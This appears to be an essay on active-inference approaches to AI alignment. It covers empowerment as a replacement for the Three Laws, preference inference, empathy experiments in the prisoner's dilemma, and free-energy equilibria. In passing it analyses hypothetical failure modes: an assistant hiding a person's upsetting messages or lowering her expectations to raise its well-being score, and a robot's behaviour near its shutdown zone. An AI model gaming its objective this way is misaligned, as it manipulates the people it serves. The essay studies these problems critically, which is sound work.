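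Sun and Firestone answered in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020). They imagined a room where an intravenous drip and a thermostat met every bodily expectation, and doubted that anyone would want to stay. Expectations about friends and hikes might lead people to leave, but in their view calling such expectations optimistic already assumes that people desire those things. They also described a man who predicts that he will drink too much tonight and asks his friends to keep an eye on him. If predictions worked as goals, his prediction should make him drink more, and his friends, who now expect it too, should encourage him.

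They were criticizing predictive processing, the wider family of theories that explain the mind through prediction, and they wrote before the alignment proposal appeared. But the drinking example applies directly to an assistant that relies on log P(d). The assistant can't tell from log P(d) what a user wants to come true unless P already separates his preferences from his forecasts.

Da Costa and colleagues call their definition "fairly established" in research on active inference. They add that when harm is measured this way, the equations reproduce known patterns in biological groups under harm, though this support is after the fact and is weak evidence about human happiness. Some of the work they cite complicates the definition. Kiverstein and Miller (2023), in *Playfulness and the meaningful life*, argue that uncertainty can help people flourish, because playful people have learned to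 tolerate and explore it when they are safe. Waugh and Sali (2023), in *Resilience as the Ability to Maintain Well-Being*, describe resilient people as keeping their beliefs about well-being stable while updating their beliefs about the situation. An objective that kept these two kinds of belief separate would give an agent less reason to make someone's life dull or lower their expectations.

### Empowerment as another replacement for the Laws

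Another way to measure how a person is doing is to look at her options. Salge and Polani (2017) proposed in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that robots should protect people's empowerment, which is how much people's actions could affect what they later perceive. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that a choice of actions could carry to later observations. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits, and if they all lead to the same result, it is zero. A prisoner in a bare cell has little empowerment even if he predicts his day accurately, so empowerment is a better measure than log evidence when people have learned to expect misery.

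Salge and Polani match each Law to a kind of empowerment. For the First Law, the robot maximises the human's empowerment. For the Second, it maximises the influence of the human's actions on what the robot perceives, which rewards the robot for staying within reach and responding reliably. For the Third, it maximises its own empowerment. In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam.

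Another simulation illustrates the shutdown problem. The robot switches off if it comes too close to a person, so its own empowerment there is zero, and maximising that alone would keep it away from people. Maximising the measure for the Second Law would instead move it towards the edge of the shutdown zone, where the measure is slightly higher because the person can stop the robot by moving. The designer still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of empowerment.

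Salge and Polani also conjecture that obedience and self-protection would emerge if a robot maximised human empowerment over a long enough period. Da Costa and colleagues later made a similar argument about harm. Choosing how far ahead the robot should look is a problem for Salge and Polani's approach too. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead might stop a bullet, but it would object to any restriction that reduces people's options now and benefits them later. The computation required grows quickly as the robot looks further ahead.

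Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment. The bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage.

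The First Law objective for a single target agent has the same gap, because it counts only harm to that agent. Including harm to everyone would close the gap if someone decides how to weigh one person's harm against another's and the AI can learn what each person wants.

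## Whether agents can infer what others want, and whether alignment needs it

An assistant that acts on people's preferences first has to infer them from what people do. But Da Costa and colleagues point out that some living things are aligned with us without modelling us, so this difficult inference may not always be necessary.

### From behaviour back to a model

Active inference predicts behaviour from a generative model. Inferring the model from the behaviour means running this calculation backwards, which researchers call solving the inverse problem. With M for the other agent's model and b for its behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

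P(M | b) ∝ P(b | M) × P(M)

The first factor is how well the model predicts the behaviour, and the second is how plausible the model was beforehand. To calculate the first factor, the observer needs to assume how the other agent acts on its model. Da Costa and colleagues suggest assuming that it minimises expected free energy, or some other known objective.

The problem becomes much easier if the observer can assume "you are like me", because it can then use its own model as its model of the other agent. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge can predict each other this way. But a teacher who makes this assumption will misread a pupil who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. She may think he was careless, when he was carefully following a wrong rule by adding the tops and bottoms separately. An AI and a person may differ much more than a teacher and a pupil, so the paper proposes that the AI learn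 the structure of the person's model as well as the numbers in it.

Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this may sound ambitious, but argue that computational psychiatry already uses the basic procedures. Researchers record a patient's choices in a task and use Bayesian model selection to find the generative model that best explains them. Da Costa and colleagues propose giving machines this ability, which is called computational phenotyping. But the researchers have usually designed the task, know what the patient saw, and compare a few models written in advance. An assistant in someone's home would have to work out most of this for itself.

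### What behaviour cannot reveal

Suppose a commuter cycles to work on 88 days out of 100 and takes the bus on the others. A common model of imperfect choice is

P(cycle) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much better she believes cycling is, and β is how reliably her choices follow that belief. If β is zero, she chooses at random. If it is negative, she tends to choose what she thinks is worse. The table gives four invented explanations of her behaviour.

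| Explanation | Advantage of cycling if she knew the facts | Advantage she believes it has (Δ) | β | Chance of cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers cycling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| She prefers it more strongly but chooses less reliably | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| She would prefer the bus but wrongly thinks it runs late | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| She prefers the bus but tends to act against her preference | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0.88 |

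If she prefers cycling, an assistant might help by getting her bicycle repaired. If she is wrong about how punctual the bus is, it should show her the figures. But the assistant could not learn which to do by watching her for another year, since all four explanations predict the same choices.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that even if an observer knew what a person would do in every situation, many combinations of preferences and ways of acting on them would fit that behaviour. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't help, because some absurd ones are about as simple as any can be. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does. The observer therefore needs assumptions about how people's choices go wrong, and these can't come from the behaviour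 alone.

This is a serious problem for the paper's method of choosing a model of another person. Da Costa and colleagues recognise that the assistant's estimate of the person's well-being depends on that model, and they propose choosing the one with the highest evidence. Model evidence penalises complexity, as Occam's razor does. Choosing by evidence can therefore rule out a model that predicts badly or is needlessly elaborate, but the commuter's four explanations predict equally well, so only the prior can favour one over the others.

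Assuming that people minimise expected free energy would rule out some explanations of their behaviour, but it would also mean that everything they do, except for random lapses, comes from their model. An assistant might then conclude that a man who keeps going back to cigarettes prefers to smoke, even though he has been trying to quit.

Asking questions would help, and Da Costa and colleagues emphasise this more than earlier work did. The assistant could also tell the commuter that the bus has been on time all month. If she then switches to the bus, it becomes more likely that she had avoided it because she wrongly thought it was unreliable. But her answers to questions are also behaviour that the assistant has to interpret. People flatter, rationalise and misremember, so the assistant needs a theory of how what they say relates to what they want.

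Strong priors can supply part of that theory. The paper's core knowledge includes assumptions about agents, and one could be that people usually move towards what they want. This would make the commuter's fourth explanation very unlikely. People infer each other's wishes well enough to live together, so useful assumptions of this kind must exist. These assumptions are least reliable for addiction, procrastination and manipulated opinions, where a well-meaning assistant would also be most likely to overrule someone.

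Some of the researchers behind *Possible Principles* have also worked on a better account of imperfect choice. *Path Divergence Objective* (Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues, 2024) derives one from the resources needed to process information, and uses it to model the gap between what people intend and what they do. If people fall short of their intentions in the way the theory describes, an assistant could use it to infer what they intended even when they did something else. That would be a substantial advance on assuming that people do what they prefer.

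### Experiments with agents that model each other

Researchers have begun to build active inference agents with theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, perceives and wants. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) gave an agent separate records of its own beliefs and of what it thought another agent believed. The agent plans by considering what the other will probably do and how that would change the world, then deciding what to do itself.

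The tests of theory of mind used a three-by-three grid. In one task, two agents had to swap opposite corners, and the shortest path for both went through the centre. Without theory of mind, they collided there and got permanently stuck. When one agent had theory of mind, it predicted the other's route and went around. In the other task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner. Without theory of mind, both went for it, and only one could eat it. An agent with theory of mind expected to lose that apple and chose with 95 per cent probability to explore elsewhere, where it found another.

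These are demonstrations on a tiny grid, and Pitliya and colleagues leave statistical comparisons over many runs to future work. The agent knew the other agent's goals and had a fixed model of it from the start. It used its predictions only to pursue its own preferences, and the two agents cooperated because their goals were compatible.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated predicting another agent from caring about it. They used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. The agent's score for an action is

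G_social = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

where G_self and G_other are the two players' expected payoffs with the sign reversed, and λ is the weight on the other player. When the agent learns about its partner, the score also includes a term for the information it expects to gain.

In 100-round games, pairs with λ = 0 never settled into cooperation, whether or not they could learn to predict each other. In pairs with the same learning ability and λ = 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. But when an agent with λ = 0.6 met one with λ = 0, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and earned 4.99 points less per round than its partner, where the largest possible gap is 5.

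The payoffs explain both results. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.4. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.2. With λ = 0.6, the agent should therefore cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do, even after learning that its partner is selfish.

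Prediction was more useful when the partner responded to what the agent did. Against a partner that copied the agent's previous move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47 per cent of the time if it considered only the current round, and 95 per cent if it planned two rounds ahead. So planning ahead can make up for weak concern when the partner reciprocates.

This is good experimental support for the paper's warning that an empathetic agent need not be benevolent. It also reveals a problem with the First Law objective, which in these terms sets λ to 1. An assistant that gives way to its own user may be doing its job, but one that protects everyone could be exploited by whoever makes the strongest demands. The Bayesian Reciprocator, developed by Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in 2025, infers other players' preferences but values their payoffs only to the extent that they appear to be cooperating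 in the same way. This protects the agent from exploitation, but few people would want an assistant to stop caring about someone who was uncooperative.

Albarracin and colleagues let their agent learn four numbers about its partner: how inclined it is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistent its choices are, and how much it cares about others. They copied the form of the partner's model from the agent's own, and the agent already knew the partner's payoffs. The agent therefore learned how its partner behaved without having to discover what outcomes the partner wanted.

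In 2025 Da Costa and colleagues wrote that the ability to represent agents with different generative models "remains to be developed". Pitliya and colleagues have since made some progress with an agent that can represent beliefs and goals that differ from its own. But no agent in either of these experiments learned the structure of another agent's model, which the alignment proposal requires.

### Alignment without a model of the other

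Da Costa and colleagues give their own counterexample to the idea that alignment requires theory of mind. Our gut bacteria are generally aligned with us, but it would be unreasonable to think they have a sophisticated understanding of us. The researchers therefore ask which interactions maximise well-being for every member of a group, and call this regime a free-energy equilibrium.

The term comes from Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Energy Equilibria*. In simplified form, each agent i minimises

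F_i = KL[Q_i(τ | π) ‖ P_i(τ)]

where τ is a possible course of events and π is the set of policies that all the agents follow. Q_i is what agent i believes will happen, and P_i is a biased model that gives high probability to what it prefers. The agents are in equilibrium when none can lower its own free energy by changing only its own policy.

This resembles a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, except that the agents may be boundedly rational, meaning they have limited ability to work out and carry out the best action. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes a standard way to represent such limits. The agent maximises its expected utility minus a penalty for departing from its default policy. Here β controls the size of the penalty, and a larger β means a smaller penalty. Suppose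 the default is to toss a coin between two options, one of which is better by one unit. The agent then chooses the better option 73 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 99 per cent if β is 5. As β increases further, the agent approaches the perfectly rational player of ordinary game theory.

Hyland and colleagues also allow agents to have biased or incorrect world models. This makes the theory more realistic, but it means that a mistake can persist in equilibrium. If the commuter wrongly believes that the bus is always late, she may never take it and never find out. She is doing the best she can given her beliefs, and the other agents may have no reason to correct her.

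Even well-informed agents can be stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. Two self-interested players in a single prisoner's dilemma both defect and earn 1 point each, although both could have earned 3 by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to hunt hares, neither gains by going after the stag. So in an equilibrium, each agent maximises its well-being only given what the others do. Hyland and colleagues propose to study cooperation by comparing free-energy equilibria with what the agents would do if they minimised their free energy jointly.

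In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) simulated agents that hold beliefs about each of the other players. The agents played games including the Stag Hunt and Chicken, a game where each player wants the other to give way. Expected free energy was not necessarily minimised for the group as a whole. Agents can therefore follow active inference individually, and even model one another, without reaching the best collective outcome.

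A later theory appears to connect the individual and the group more closely. Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, assign an energy to every possible coalition of agents. They show that the collective free energy is lowest when each coalition's probability falls exponentially with its energy. They argue that this state is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could lower its own free energy much by acting differently.

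The argument shows that a change by one agent cannot lower the group's free energy, but its conclusion is about the agent's own free energy, and it doesn't show how the two are related. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 6 points, but either player could gain 2 points by defecting. The conclusion therefore needs a further condition that ties each agent's interests to the group's, which is what alignment is supposed to achieve.

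Bouchaffra and colleagues support their theory with simulations of 50 neurons, 30 fish and 5 artificial agents. In all three, an agent's influence on the group was greatest when its senses were moderately precise. But the simulations use similar mathematical models under different names, and they measure influence, not well-being.

Da Costa and colleagues also cite simulations in which populations converge to equilibria where all agents share the same generative model and preferences, although this may take as long as evolution does. These simulations are less informative about AI because agents with identical preferences are already largely aligned. The gut bacteria are a better comparison, since their interests only partly overlap with ours. But they can cause a fatal infection if they reach the bloodstream, so our safety also depends on the gut lining and the immune system.

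Permissions, monitoring and laws could serve a similar purpose for AI, and none of them requires the AI to understand anyone's mind, so alignment does not always need an empathetic agent. But whoever designs these arrangements still has to know what people want, and an assistant that takes on unfamiliar tasks for particular people will often have to find out for itself what they want.

### Where agents end and what they are trying to do

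These questions also belong to agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how to describe their goals. The paper does not use the term, but it shares both problems and authors with the field. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and Hyland worked with the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit on both free-energy equilibria and the path divergence objective. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, also lists Kulveit as an author of work on language models as unusual active inference agents and on humanity's gradual loss of power to AI.

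One shared problem is where to draw the boundary between an agent and its world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast someone playing a video game with someone living in the real world. The player interacts with the game only by watching the screen and using the controller. A real agent is part of its environment, smaller than it, and made of the same kind of stuff. It can change itself, and it may have no well-defined inputs and outputs.

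Active inference comes closer to this picture than theories that place the agent outside the world, because it treats the agent as a physical part of the whole system. It also predicts that agents will use simplified models. But Da Costa and colleagues assume a fixed boundary between the agent and the world, which is harder to justify if an AI can rewrite its own code, add new sensors or run as many copies.

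Copies also complicate the prisoner's dilemma. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent should act as if it were also choosing for its copies. If two identical programs are certain to make the same choice, each can expect 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so even selfish copies might cooperate. The agents in the empathy experiment predict each other from past moves and treat the partner's current move as independent of their own. A theory of agents that run as many copies would need to specify when this assumption of independence is justified.

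A person's well-being is the log evidence for the data she receives, so it also depends on where we draw the boundary around her. If an assistant sorts her messages, it controls part of her sensory input and can raise her score by hiding the upsetting ones, without improving anything the messages describe.

Causal models of incentives could help find such problems before anyone builds the agent. Da Costa and colleagues cite work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who draw diagrams with arrows from an agent's decision, through the things it affects, to the outcome on which it is scored. The agent may have an incentive to control anything on a path from the decision to that outcome. In a diagram of the First Law objective, the assistant's incentive to change a person's expectations would appear as a path from its decision, through her expectations, to her harm.

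Da Costa and colleagues suggest that structure learning could construct these diagrams automatically and measure how strong an incentive is, not just show that it exists. A designer could also use the diagram to change the objective. Scoring the person's future by her current expectations would remove the path through her later expectations, but the assistant would then also ignore any change of mind she came to by herself.
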